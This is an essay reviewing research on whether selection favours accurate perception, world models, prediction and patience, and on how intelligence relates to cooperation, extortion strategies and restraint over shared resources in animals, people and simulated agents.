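The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman argues, much more radically, that natural selection favours perceptions that guide useful action, and that these need not resemble the world at all. *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* (2020), by Prakash, Stephens, Hoffman and others, defends this with a theorem about two strategies. Worden (2024), in *Three Dimensional Spatial Cognition*, describes the strategies as those of a "truth-first" animal, which uses its senses to estimate the state of the world, and a "fitness-first" animal, which uses them only to maximise its payoff. The theorem shows that the fitness-first strategy does consistently better.

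Suppose an animal must choose between two pools. Judging by its senses, the first has a 40% chance of being fresh, a 30% chance of being mildly poisonous and a 30% chance of being very poisonous. Fresh water is worth 5 and poisonous water is worth 0. The second pool is known to be muddy, which is worth 3. The truth-first animal assumes each pool is in its most probable state, so it treats the first as fresh, drinks there and gets 2 on average. The fitness-first animal compares the pools' average payoffs and drinks from the muddy one, which gives it 3.

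The truth-first animal loses here because it discards its uncertainty. An animal that kept all three probabilities would also choose the muddy pool, and its picture of the world would be more accurate than the truth-first animal's. The fitness-first animal needs either those same probabilities to work out its average payoff or an evolved rule that gives the same answer. The theorem is therefore good evidence against acting on a single best guess, but weak evidence that selection makes perception inaccurate.

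*On the Evolution of Subjective Experience* (2020) calls the basic result circular, because it favours whatever improves fitness without explaining how an animal could find the features that matter. Worden argues that fitness sometimes requires truth. Martínez's *Usefulness Drives Representations to Truth* (2019) offers a family of counterexamples to Hoffman's view. Shtraukh-Adamsky and colleagues connect Martínez's work with information that is useful only in combination. For instance, a bird that navigates by the sun has to know both the sun's position and the time of day.

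Changing environments also favour accuracy. *Does Evolution Favor Accurate Perception?* (Angelucci et al., 2021) added environmental change to a model like Hoffman's and found that organisms with at least partly accurate perception did better. An animal that perceives berries only as "good" or "bad" has trouble adjusting if the blue ones become edible and the red ones poisonous, while an animal that sees their colour can learn the new rule.

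Berke and colleagues argued in 2022 that having many tasks has a similar effect. In the four-state world, an animal needs only 1 bit to answer one yes-or-no question, but it has to tell all four states apart to answer any two of the three questions without mistakes. Selection may therefore favour a crude picture of the world in a specialist and a much more accurate one in an animal that does many things.

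### Must a competent agent have a model of its world?

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a version of this for goals. They use "world model" to mean a model that gives the probability of each possible next state after each action. Elsewhere in AI research, the term can also refer to video generators or learned simulators.

Their theorem assumes a world with finitely many states and at least two actions, in which the agent sees the full state, the rules never change, and every state can be reached from every other. The agent receives a goal with up to n steps and follows a fixed rule for choosing its actions. For every such goal, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. An observer who knows only how the agent would act on each goal can then estimate any transition probability P with an error of at most

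√(2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The proof uses either-or goals. Suppose an observer wants to know how often pulling a lever opens a door. The observer could give the agent two ways to succeed over 100 pulls, such as opening the door more than 60 times or opening it at most 60 times. The agent's first action shows which option it is pursuing. The observer can vary the threshold to find where the agent switches options, and use that point to estimate roughly how often the lever works.

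For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.24 for goals with 11 steps and 0.07 for goals with 101. An agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible chance of success on goals with 1,001 steps must still reveal P to within about 0.07. Relative to P, the bound is looser for rare events, so an agent can do well without knowing much about them.

Real agents may fail some goals completely, which violates the theorem's condition. Richens and colleagues tested such agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, and still recovered a fairly accurate model of the environment from the agents' choices. The model's average error fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

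In 2024, Richens and Tom Everitt had already shown that an agent able to adapt to a wide enough range of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model. Suppose two warning lights always come on together. An agent can plan well without knowing whether one triggers the other, but if somebody cuts a wire, it needs to know which light depends on which. Adapting to new environments therefore requires more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same one.

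These theorems have limits. An agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action needs no world model in Richens and colleagues' sense, and they prove that even its best possible choices may reveal nothing about the probabilities. The 2025 theorem also covers only agents that see everything relevant, although *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends it to agents with a partial view. In both, an agent "contains" a world model if an observer could work out the model from the agent's behaviour, whether or not the agent consults it when planning. Even an impossibly large table listing the right action for every goal would contain a world model in this sense.

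Richens and colleagues' theorem shows what an animal needs to reach many long-range goals, but it doesn't explain why selection would favour such an animal over a specialist. Competition, diet or culture could still be the reason. Richens and colleagues therefore go too far in suggesting that their result could explain how abilities such as planning and social understanding arose without special pressures such as a complex social life.

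### Is prediction what intelligence is?

The physicist and biologist Christoph Adami, in *The Use of Information Theory in Evolutionary Biology* (2011), describes information as what lets its holder predict better than chance. He suggests that the ability to predict far into the future may be the ultimate measure of complexity "and perhaps even intelligence". The AI researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas goes further in *What Is Intelligence?* (2025), where he argues that prediction is fundamental to both intelligence and life.

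Adami's emphasis on the far future is important because a measure of moment-to-moment prediction can miss much of an agent's ability. He reviews an experiment in which Jeffrey Edlund and colleagues evolved simulated agents for 50,000 generations in a maze that required memory. Across 64 runs, they compared several measures of information processing, including how well an agent's actions predicted what its sensors would detect next. A measure of how far the parts of an agent's "brain" worked together as a whole correlated most strongly with fitness, with a rank correlation of 0.94. An agent that finds its way from memory may act correctly even when its actions have little connection with what it currently senses.

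If any prediction counts, the definition is too broad in the same way as Brennan and Lo's, which includes bacteria. A dormant seed that germinates at a certain age predicts the weather better than chance, but it can use the prediction for only one decision. The definition therefore has to include the range of decisions a prediction can inform as well as its accuracy.

Prediction also doesn't include choosing an action. In the four-state world, an agent that can tell all the berries apart has all the information it needs for a new question, but it still does badly if it keeps using its old rule instead of learning how to apply that information. Chen expanded his definition to include the ability to benefit from predictions for the same reason.

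Prediction is more likely to be part of intelligence than most traits people associate with it. An agent that couldn't predict the effects of its actions would be worse at reaching almost any goal that takes several steps, whether selfish, generous or trivial. Detailed knowledge of the world is more like a usual result of intelligence than a part of it, since agents with many goals tend to need it but specialists may not. Sharp senses are a separate trait, since an eagle's eyesight doesn't make it better than a person at predicting what will happen next.

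## Is delayed gratification part of intelligence?

If a jay predicts that a mealworm will appear in a minute but eats a piece of bread first and loses its chance at the worm, it gains nothing from the prediction. Acting on a prediction sometimes means waiting. Delayed gratification is giving up a smaller reward now for a larger one later, and people and animals that do well on cognitive tests tend to be better at it. Thurstone's definition of intelligence also comes close to requiring it, since it begins with holding back an instinctive response. But waiting can be a mistake, so it isn't obvious that a more patient agent is more intelligent.

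### When waiting pays

An agent's discount factor is the number between 0 and 1 by which it multiplies a reward for each step it must wait. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 10 that is two steps away is worth 10 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 8.1 now. An agent with a discount factor closer to 1 is more patient.

One reason to discount a reward is that it may disappear. Suppose an animal finds an unripe fruit that is worth 1 if eaten now and 3 if eaten ripe, but at each step a rival takes it with probability 0.2. The chance that the fruit is still there after t steps is 0.8^t, so waiting t steps for it to ripen is worth 3 × 0.8^t on average. If ripening takes four steps, waiting is worth 1.23, which is more than eating the fruit at once. If it takes five, waiting is worth 0.98, which is slightly less.

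| Chance of losing the fruit at each step | Discount factor | Longest wait that pays |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 21 steps |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 10 steps |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 4 steps |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 2 steps |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | None |

How long it is best to wait therefore depends on how common rivals are. An animal that always waited ten steps would do well with few rivals but badly with many.

An agent may also care less about later rewards. If it faces the 0.2 risk and also values a reward 10% less for each step of delay, its overall discount factor is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, and it will wait at most three steps. An agent without this preference that faced a risk of 0.28 would behave the same way, so an observer could not tell the two apart from their waiting times alone.

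*Social influences on delayed gratification in New Caledonian crows and Eurasian jays* compared birds' choices when they were alone, beside a competitor, and beside a bird that did not compete. The jays took the immediate, less preferred food more often when another bird was there, especially a competitor. The crows waited for the better food regardless. Since a jay has good reason to hurry when a rival is present, its choice to stop waiting doesn't suggest that it has become less intelligent.

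### Self-control in animals

*The Evolution of Self-Control* (MacLean, Hare and colleagues, 2014) reported tests of 567 animals from 36 species of mammals and birds. In one task, an animal found food in the same container three times, then watched the experimenter move it to another container before it could search. In the other, the animal learned to take food from an opaque cylinder through the open end, then had to do the same with a transparent cylinder instead of bumping into the side.

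Species with larger brains did better overall. Absolute brain volume accounted for 43% to 60% of the variation in the cylinder task and in the combined score, although the Asian elephant, which had the largest brain, did worst at following the moved food. Brain volume relative to body size accounted for only 3% of the variation in the combined score. Among primates, species with more varied diets did better, but group size made no difference. These results fit the ecological explanations of intelligence better than the social ones.

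Neither task involves waiting, however. An animal that searches in the right place gets the food immediately. *The comparative science of "self-control"* praises the size of the data set but argues that it gives no insight into the evolution of self-control. Brain volume is also a less reliable guide outside mammals. *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation* found that these birds could match apes at holding back a movement despite their much smaller brains.

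Dunbar and Shultz (2025), in *Self-control has a social role in primates*, reanalysed several datasets and concluded that the usual tasks measure different abilities. In seven primate species, the ability to follow moved food correlated with willingness to wait for a larger reward, while three tasks that required getting round an obstacle formed a separate group. They found that the first two abilities were linked to group size, contrary to what MacLean and colleagues had reported.

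Seven species is too few to settle how many abilities there are. Dunbar and Shultz also conclude that only monkeys and apes can hold back to get a better option later. Yet they accept that cuttlefish are good at delaying gratification, which they class as a foraging skill in cuttlefish.

The cuttlefish experiment gave each of six animals a choice between eating a piece of king prawn at once and waiting for a live grass shrimp, which it preferred (University of Cambridge, *Cuttlefish show their intelligence by snubbing sub-standard snacks*). The researchers lengthened the delay ten seconds at a time. *Cuttlefish exert self-control in a delay of gratification task* reports that the animals' longest waits ranged from 50 to 130 seconds. The animals that waited longer were also quicker to learn which of two markers went with a reward, and quicker to relearn when the researchers switched the reward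 to the other marker.

A sample of six is enough to show that cuttlefish can wait, but it is weak evidence that waiting is linked to intelligence. The researchers suggest that the ability is a by-product of staying camouflaged on the sea bed for long periods and coming out only briefly to feed. If so, it could have evolved without any general selection for intelligence.

Schnell, Boeckle and Clayton (2022), in *Waiting for a better possibility*, gave ten Eurasian jays a choice between bread or cheese in an open drawer and a mealworm in a closed, transparent one. The mealworm's drawer opened after 5 to 320 seconds if the bird left the other food alone. The jays' longest waits ranged from 20 to 320 seconds. When a barrier kept the worm out of reach even after the delay, they ate the bread or cheese, so they were not just waiting out of habit.

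The jays also took five tests of memory, learning and understanding of hidden objects. Birds that ranked higher on these tests also tended to rank higher for patience, with a rank correlation of 0.96 when the immediate food was their second favourite and 0.72 when it was their third. A single score accounted for 93% of the variation across the five tests, far more than in the babblers or the magpies. The true link is probably weaker, since these results are very neat and come from only ten birds.

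The cleverer jays may also have learned more quickly what the symbols on the drawers meant. Schnell and colleagues reply that patience was about equally related to scores on all five tests, and that four of the tests did not require a bird to hold back a response. This is a good reason to think inhibition alone doesn't explain the link, but a fast learner would probably do well on all five tests.

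The chimpanzee study is larger, and it is more informative because it distinguished choosing to wait from managing to do so. Beran and Hopkins (2018), in *Self-Control in Chimpanzees Relates to General Intelligence*, gave 40 chimpanzees a task of this kind and a set of cognitive tests, none of which directly measured self-control. The chimpanzees' general scores were most closely related to how well they waited once they had chosen to, and less closely to how often they chose to wait. Other species can also choose to wait without managing it. Miller, Boeckle and colleagues (2019), in *Self‐control in crows, parrots and nonhuman primates*, review evidence that capuchin monkeys often do this.

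### Patience and intelligence in people

Researchers usually measure adults' patience by asking them to choose between sums of money, such as $50 today or $80 in three months. *Delay discounting and intelligence* (Shamosh and Gray, 2008) combined 24 studies and found that more intelligent people discounted later rewards less, with an average correlation of −0.23. The correlation did not depend on how the studies measured discounting or intelligence, but it was weaker in studies that left the payment partly to chance. The review *Individual Differences in Intertemporal Choice* reports that large studies since then have found correlations of similar strength, between about 0.17 and 0.31.

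The link is therefore well established but modest. A correlation of 0.23 means differences in intelligence account for only about 5% of the variation in patience, so many people are high in one and low in the other.

The best-known evidence comes from the marshmallow test, which the psychologist Walter Mischel and his colleagues gave to children at a preschool on the Stanford campus. A child could eat one treat at any time or get a larger helping by waiting until the experimenter came back. Among the 35 children who could see the treat, received no coaching, and had SAT scores available years later, waiting time correlated 0.57 with math scores and 0.42 with verbal scores.

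Watts, Duncan and Quan (2018), in *Revisiting the Marshmallow Test*, looked for the same link in 918 children from ten parts of the United States. They focused on the 552 whose mothers had not completed college, partly because 68% of the other children waited the full seven minutes, so the test could not measure how much longer they might have waited. Each extra minute of waiting at age four predicted achievement about a tenth of a standard deviation higher at age 15. That link was half as strong as in the original studies, and it shrank by another two thirds when they adjusted for family background, home environment and early cognitive ability. Most of the link came from the difference between children who could wait at least 20 seconds and those who could not.

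Patience added little to a prediction that already took early cognitive ability and background into account. But adjusting for cognitive ability also removed any part of the link that patience shares with intelligence. The results therefore can't show that patience and intelligence have little to do with each other, though some people read them that way.

How long a preschooler waits also seems to be a poor predictor of later success. *Predicting mid-life capital formation with pre-school delay of gratification* followed up 113 of Mischel's original children in their late forties and found an average correlation of 0.02 between how long they had waited and measures of capital such as wealth.

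### Why do intelligent agents wait longer?

Patience and intelligence may be related because both draw on working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. To wait for a second marshmallow, a child has to keep thinking of it while looking at the first. In *Better Working Memory and Motor Inhibition in Children Who Delayed Gratification*, the children who waited had better working memory and were better at stopping a movement. Schnell and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people chose smaller, immediate rewards more often when they had to remember other things at the same time.

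This experiment is the best evidence for the explanation because the researchers varied the load on memory themselves. But distracted people may simply choose more carelessly. If a careful person would choose to wait in most of the trials, careless answers will look like impatience.

Shamosh, DeYoung and colleagues (2008), in *Individual differences in delay discounting*, tested 103 adults and found that working memory did not help predict discounting once they accounted for general intelligence. Activity in a region at the front of the brain during memory tasks partly explained the link between intelligence and patience. Working memory therefore probably contributes to this link, but as one of several processes that intelligent people are good at.

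Better prediction is another possible explanation. Someone who can picture next month clearly may give more weight to a reward that arrives then. *Episodic future thinking predicts differences in delay discounting* links patience to the ability to imagine specific future events. However, the link held after the researchers controlled for abstract reasoning, so the ability to imagine future events affects patience at least partly independently of measured intelligence.

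Being able to predict also doesn't always make waiting the better choice. An animal that can tell a rival is about to take the fruit should eat it now. Good predictors should be better at choosing when to wait, and they will wait longer only where waiting usually brings a better reward. The jays were not very good at this. They tended to give up only after waiting about as long as they ever did, and Schnell and colleagues suggest that they could not tell in advance how long a delay would last. A bird that could tell would have eaten the bread straight away on the longest trials.

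People's circumstances could also be the explanation. A child from a secure home may do better on tests and also have more reason to believe that a promised treat will arrive. In *Varieties of trust in preschoolers’ learning and practical decisions*, children waited an average of 734 seconds out of a possible 900 for a second marshmallow. Children who had first seen an adult fail to keep commitments waited 535 seconds if the failures had bad outcomes and 394 seconds if they had good ones. Since the children waited less even when the outcomes were good, disappointment can't be the whole reason, and they may have been responding to the adult's unreliability.

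This shows that circumstances affect patience, but not how much of the link between patience and intelligence they explain. Watts and colleagues' adjustments suggest that background matters for the link between waiting and school achievement. Circumstances are less likely to explain the link in the jays, which lived together in one aviary as a single social group, though dominant birds might have had less reason to hurry. In people, all three explanations are probably partly right.

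### Ability or goals?

If patience were part of intelligence, an agent without it would be worse at reaching almost every kind of goal. The ability to hold back when a plan requires it passes this test. Even a burglar who cares only about tonight has to wait for the guard to walk past. An agent that always took the nearest reward would fail at most goals that take several steps, however selfish or short-term.

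How much weight an agent gives to distant rewards is a matter of preference, not intelligence. Suppose a trader wants as much money as possible by this evening and doesn't care about next year. She could be very good at forecasting prices and wait hours for the right moment to trade, but still turn down a deal that would make her rich in six months. Legg and Hutter's measure would give her a lower score for turning it down, because it adds up all the rewards she ever earns. Yudkowsky's optimisation power would not, because it ranks outcomes by what the agent wants.

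The trader could be excellent at getting what she wants even if she is wrong to discount a reward merely because it comes later. The objection that no intelligent agent would do so, since the same agent will be there to enjoy the reward, may be a good one, but it is about what she ought to want.

More patience isn't always better, even for someone who cares about the future. If a savings account pays 5% a year, a person who turns down $100 now for $104 next year ends up with less than if they had saved the $100. Basile and Toplak (2015), in *Four converging measures of temporal discounting and their relationships with intelligence*, therefore scored university students only on choices where waiting offered a good return compared with simple interest. Such a score is closer to a measure of competence because it gives no credit for waiting when waiting is a bad deal.

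Another kind of impatience looks more like a lack of ability. *A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting* (Cheung, Tymula and Wang, 2025) covers 86 studies of a model in which people discount the future at a steady rate but also multiply every delayed reward by a further number, β, because it isn't immediate. Suppose β is 0.7 and there is no other discounting. A person offered a reward of 1 in ten days or 1.2 in eleven values them at 0.7 and 0.84, and plans to wait for the larger. On the tenth day, the smaller reward is immediate and worth 1, while the larger is still worth 0.84, so the person takes the smaller.

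An agent with a constant discount factor may be far more impatient than this, but it never abandons its plans merely because a reward has come closer. The chimpanzee results point to the same distinction, because general intelligence was more closely related to sticking to a decision to wait than to making one. Patience as a preference is therefore better seen as a trait separate from intelligence. It helps an agent in some settings, such as sustaining cooperation with a partner, and harms it in others.

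The marshmallow test can't show whether a child who rings the bell after 20 seconds lost control or decided that one marshmallow now was better than two later.

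## Does intelligence produce cooperation and restraint?

Cooperation means giving something up to benefit another agent. Restraint means passing up an available gain because of its effect on others or on a shared resource. Either can serve an agent's own goals. Patient agents should find it easier to cooperate, because the benefit of treating a partner well often arrives later. An intelligent agent should be good at noticing when cooperation or restraint serves its goals, but also when it would gain more by cheating.

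### When cooperation pays

The usual model of this choice is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each decide whether to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will do. *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* explains it with these payoffs:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff for cooperating | 3 | 0 |
| Payoff for defecting | 5 | 1 |

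A player earns more by defecting, whatever the partner does. Two players who each do what is best for themselves therefore get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

Repetition can change this. Suppose each player cooperates until the other defects, and then defects forever. If δ is each player's discount factor, then:

1. Cooperating in every round is worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + …, which comes to 3 ÷ (1 − δ).
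2. Defecting now brings 5, followed by 1 in every later round, which comes to 5 + δ ÷ (1 − δ).
3. Cooperating is at least as good if 3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ, which means that δ must be at least 0.5.

A player has to allow for the chance that the game ends, just as the animal waiting for fruit to ripen had to allow for rivals. If there is only a 50% chance of another round, even a fairly patient player has a discount factor below 0.5 and does better by defecting, however intelligent it is.

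Passing the threshold makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. If both players always defect, neither has a reason to change, since cooperating alone would earn 0 instead of 1. Under permanent punishment, one accidental defection ends cooperation for good. Tit-for-tat starts by cooperating and then copies the partner's last move, so it forgives a partner who returns to cooperation. It won the computer tournaments run by the political scientist Robert Axelrod, but *Evolution of strategies in iterated games* notes that it too copes badly with mistakes. *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies* (Glynatsi, Knight and Harper, 2024) compared 195 strategies in thousands of tournaments and found none that did well against every mix of opponents.

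### Does cooperation select for intelligence?

An animal that responds to its partners' behaviour has to remember it, unlike one that always defects. In *Cooperation and the evolution of intelligence*, McNally, Brown and Jackson (2012) used simulated populations of 50 small neural networks to test whether this need for memory could favour larger brains.

Each network took as input its own and its partner's payoffs from the previous round, and produced a probability of cooperating in the next. Mutations could add or remove internal nodes, up to ten for calculation and ten for memory. A network with no internal nodes always cooperated or always defected. Every network played every other, and its fitness was its average payoff minus a penalty for its number of nodes. The researchers ran ten populations for 50,000 generations in the prisoner's dilemma and another ten in the snowdrift game, where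 a player whose partner defects still does better by cooperating.

Larger networks had the greatest advantage when cooperation was rising from the level expected in a single meeting, which is zero in the prisoner's dilemma and 23% in this snowdrift game. At that stage, networks met both partners worth cooperating with and partners to guard against. Once cooperation was common, networks that always cooperated could spread without the penalty for extra nodes. Defectors and more devious networks, including some that cooperated at first and defected later, then exploited them, and the cycle began again.

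Cooperation therefore selected for intelligence, but more intelligent populations did not reliably cooperate more. In the prisoner's dilemma, populations with larger networks cooperated somewhat less on average, with a rank correlation of −0.23. In the snowdrift game, the correlation was almost zero. In both games, cooperation varied more and reached higher maximum levels when networks were larger.

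McNally and colleagues acknowledge that the number of nodes measures a network's potential for complex behaviour, not how wisely it behaves. Each population played only one game, with no food to find and no choice of partners. The model shows that dealing with partners who may cheat can be enough to favour larger networks, but it does not show that this enlarged any real species' brain. González-Forero and Gardner's model, in which foragers could rely on their partners, gave the opposite result. Whether cooperation favours intelligence probably depends on how much partners can be trusted.

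Cooperation may also depend on conflict with outsiders. *Collective action and the collaborative brain* (Gavrilets, 2015) presents a model in which the ability to work together was more likely to evolve first through conflict between groups. Groups only later used and improved it in dealing with nature.

### Do more intelligent people cooperate more?

For *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (2019), Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos tested university students' intelligence on one day and had them play repeated games on another. In the main sessions, the researchers separated high scorers from low scorers, and students played only within their own group, without knowing how the groups had been formed.

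In their prisoner's dilemma, a player earned 50 for exploiting a partner, 48 for mutual cooperation, 25 for mutual defection and 12 for being exploited. After each round, the pair had a 75% chance of playing another, and when a game ended everyone got a new partner. Both groups cooperated about equally at first. Cooperation then rose to 80–90% among the high scorers but stayed at about 40% among the low scorers.

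When the chance of another round was only 50%, cooperation was low in both groups, apart from one session of high scorers, so the high scorers were not simply nicer. In theory, the payoffs could have supported cooperation, because if players punish defection permanently, the discount factor needs to be only (50 − 48) ÷ (50 − 25) = 0.08. This threshold seems to be a poor guide to what people will do when they are unsure of one another.

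The difference between the groups also vanished in some games:

- In the stag hunt, two players who hunt a stag together get 48 each. Hunting a hare pays 25 whatever the partner does, and hunting a stag alone pays nothing. Both groups soon settled on the stag.
- In the battle of the sexes, the players earn something only if they coordinate, but one then gets 48 and the other 25. The fair solution is to take turns. High scorers did so more often, but both groups coordinated about equally often and earned virtually the same.

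Once players are cooperating in these two games, nobody can gain even briefly by stopping. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player can gain 2 extra points in any round by defecting while the other cooperates. When Proto and colleagues added a similar temptation to a version of the battle of the sexes, the high scorers again did better. Low scorers were more likely to defect straight after a round of mutual cooperation, which gained them 2 points but often lost them far more later. Like the chimpanzees that chose to wait but didn't manage it, they seem to have had trouble sticking to a plan.

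People usually meet partners of varying ability. In *Intelligence, Errors and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2022) compared groups separated by intelligence score with mixed groups, using 214 participants in Heidelberg. Mixing raised average earnings. Low scorers cooperated and earned more than they did among themselves, while high scorers earned slightly less. High scorers also became harsher and were less likely to resume cooperating after a partner defected. This makes sense if partners often make mistakes, because a forgiving strategy then loses more.

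*Intelligence and strategy choice in indefinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma games* (2025) closely replicated the 2022 experiment and confirmed its main findings. More intelligent people were more likely to cooperate conditionally and made fewer errors in carrying out their strategies, but intelligence did not predict whether people cooperated in the first round.

Some of this steadiness may come from consistent decision-making rather than intelligence. In *Rationality and Cooperation*, Moghaddasi Kelishomi, Sgroi and Sofianos (2026) grouped 256 people by how consistent they were in 25 choices about dividing points between two accounts. Cooperation approached 80% in the most consistent quarter, compared with about 50% in the rest. Consistency was only mildly correlated with intelligence. It was associated with fewer lapses in following a strategy, whereas intelligence seemed to help people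 respond correctly to their partners' moves. The earlier experiments did not measure consistency separately, so some of the effect attributed to intelligence may have been due to consistency.

### Extortion and generosity

The same skill at responding to a partner can be used to exploit that partner. *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (Press and Dyson, 2012) introduces strategies that guarantee their user an unfair share of the gains from cooperation.

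With the same payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, an extortioner might cooperate with probability 11/13 after mutual cooperation, 1/2 after being exploited and 7/26 after exploiting the partner, and always defect after mutual defection. In the long run, the extortioner's gain over the mutual-defection payoff of 1 is then three times the partner's. If the partner always cooperates, the extortioner averages 3.73 per round and the partner 1.91. If the partner always defects, both average 1.

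The partner therefore scores highest by cooperating fully, even though the extortioner benefits more. Intelligence can help a player practise extortion, and it can also help the victim resist. Press and Dyson conclude that a partner who merely adjusts its play to raise its own score will give in. A partner who understands that the extortioner also has a strategy, and might change it, can refuse to cooperate until the terms improve.

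Extortion does badly when extortioners have to live with one another. Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied it in evolving populations alongside what they call generous strategies. When cooperation breaks down, a generous player falls further below the payoff for mutual cooperation than the partner does. Suppose the partner's shortfall is 60% of the generous player's. Against the extortioner above, the average payoffs are:

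| | Against an extortioner | Against a generous player |
|---|---|---|
| Extortioner earns | 1 | 2 |
| Generous player earns | 1.33 | 3 |

The extortioner beats the generous player by 2 to 1.33 whenever they meet, so it would win if there were only one player of each type. In a large population, however, generous players earn more on average, whatever the mix, because they do better than extortioners against both types. This clearly shows the difference between beating rivals and reaching goals.

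Stewart and Plotkin prove that such a strategy can be only so generous if it is to resist every alternative. When selection is weak and the population has N players, the partner's shortfall must be at least (N + 1) ÷ (2N − 1) of the strategy's own, or about 51% for 100 players. In simulations that allowed any strategy based on the previous round, populations spent more than 100 times as long near these robust generous strategies as chance would predict. Extortion succeeded only in very small populations.

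Results from experiments with people are more mixed. Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma*, found that extortioners beat each of their human opponents but earned less than generous players. People punished extortion by refusing to cooperate fully, even though this also reduced their own earnings. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, reported that extortioners could earn more than generous players. *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* found that extortioners were harder to restrain when being more competitive earned a bonus.

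Extortioners would be more dangerous if they could recognise one another, because they could then cooperate among themselves and exploit everyone else. *The Art of War* describes work by Christoph Adami and Arend Hintze showing that strategies like Press and Dyson's are generally unstable in evolving populations but can be effective if players can identify their opponents' types. Recognition can itself evolve. In *Evolution reinforces cooperation with the emergence of self-recognition mechanisms* (2018), Knight, Harper and colleagues trained strategies to survive in evolving populations, and some developed "handshakes", opening sequences of moves by which they recognised their own kind.

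### Is it an advantage to be unable to cheat?

Recognition matters even more if partners meet only once, because nobody can punish a cheat later. The philosopher David Gauthier argued in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) that keeping agreements can still benefit an agent. People want partners who will keep their word, so an agent disposed to do so gets opportunities that a known cheat does not. Gauthier's agent adopts this disposition because agents who have it do better, and it keeps agreements only with those it expects to keep them too.

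The argument depends on how visible the disposition is. Suppose half of a population are keepers and half are cheats, and each meeting is a single prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs above. Two keepers recognise each other and cooperate in 80% of their meetings. A cheat fools a keeper into cooperating in 20% of their meetings. In all other meetings both players defect and get 1.

- A keeper averages 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 × 2 − 0.5 × 0.2 × 1 = 1.7.
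- A cheat averages 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 4 = 1.4.

If cheats fool keepers 40% of the time, the average payoff is 1.6 for keepers and 1.8 for cheats. With these payoffs and equal numbers, keepers do better than cheats only if they recognise each other more than two and a half times as often as cheats fool them. When keepers are rarer, they have to be better at telling each other from cheats.

One objection is that an agent that appears trustworthy but cheats when it is safe would get the same partners as one that keeps its agreements, and earn more from them. Gauthier replied that people are neither completely transparent nor completely opaque, and that those who keep agreements have good reason to get better at spotting cheats. The economist Robert Frank similarly suggested in 1988 that emotions such as guilt are useful partly because they are hard to fake.

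These replies are plausible for people who know each other well. But intelligence improves deception as well as detection, and Gauthier's argument doesn't show that detection will stay ahead. The philosopher Derek Parfit separately objected that even if it is rational to become someone who keeps agreements, it doesn't follow that keeping a particular one is rational once the partner has already done their part. An agent that reconsidered every promise on its merits might abandon the disposition that won it partners.

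Visibility can also reduce cooperation when it makes partners wary. In *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues (2024) found that telling players about each other's intelligence reduced cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. More intelligent players were less trusting of partners with lower ability.

### Restraint over shared resources

A commons is a resource that many agents can use and none can easily keep the others from using. In the ecologist Garrett Hardin's example, herders share a pasture. Suppose there are ten herders, and an extra cow brings its owner 10 but does 15 worth of damage to the grazing, spread equally over all ten. The owner gains 10 − 1.5 = 8.5, so each herder has a reason to add a cow. If they all do, each gains 10 and loses 15, for a net loss of 5.

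This is a prisoner's dilemma with ten players, which is harder to solve by retaliation than one with two, because a herder who responds to a greedy neighbour by adding more cows also hurts the eight who held back. Better prediction doesn't solve it. A herder who foresaw exactly how the pasture would be ruined would still gain 8.5 by adding a cow, and might hurry to add it before the grass ran out.

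People sometimes manage shared resources well. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied pastures, fisheries and irrigation systems that their users had sustained for generations, in some cases centuries. The users typically watched one another and punished violations lightly at first and more severely if they continued. Intelligence presumably helps people devise such rules, but the rules work by changing each user's incentives.

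The psychologist Robert Sternberg includes this kind of restraint in his definition of intelligence. In his account of adaptive intelligence, people act intelligently when they help to preserve the conditions that they and others need in the long run. He points out that average IQ scores rose by about 30 points during the twentieth century, yet people have still dealt badly with problems such as climate change. He concludes that IQ tests measure too narrow a set of skills.

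Sternberg is right that a species can be full of good problem-solvers and still destroy what it lives on, but this doesn't show that its members lack an ability. A herder who adds a cow to a shared pasture has not misjudged the grass or miscalculated the gain, and getting better at either would not save the pasture. Sternberg's adaptive intelligence is a reasonable standard for a community that has to act together, but when applied to individuals, it mixes how well they reason with how much they care about others.

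Arold (2021), in *Intrinsic negative feedback as a limiting factor*, goes further and proposes that high intelligence tends to undermine itself. Like Mayr, he asks why only one species has developed the kind of intelligence that supports a technological society. He doubts that high intelligence is rare only because it is difficult to evolve, since the human brain is more or less an enlarged primate brain, and other animals also use tools, learn from each other and live in complex groups. He suggests that the emotional and social complexity high intelligence requires also does harm, and that selection usually stops it from evolving far.

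One of Arold's examples is the capuchin monkey, which is clever, sociable and aggressive. Its main cause of death is fighting with other capuchins. Another is a group of long-tailed macaques on islands in Thailand that use stone tools to open shellfish. Their tools work so well that they have severely depleted the shellfish. As the shellfish get smaller, the macaques use smaller stones, and the technique may eventually stop being worthwhile. Arold speculates that human ancestors escaped such setbacks because their brains grew quickly while they lived at very low densities, about ten individuals per 100 square kilometres.

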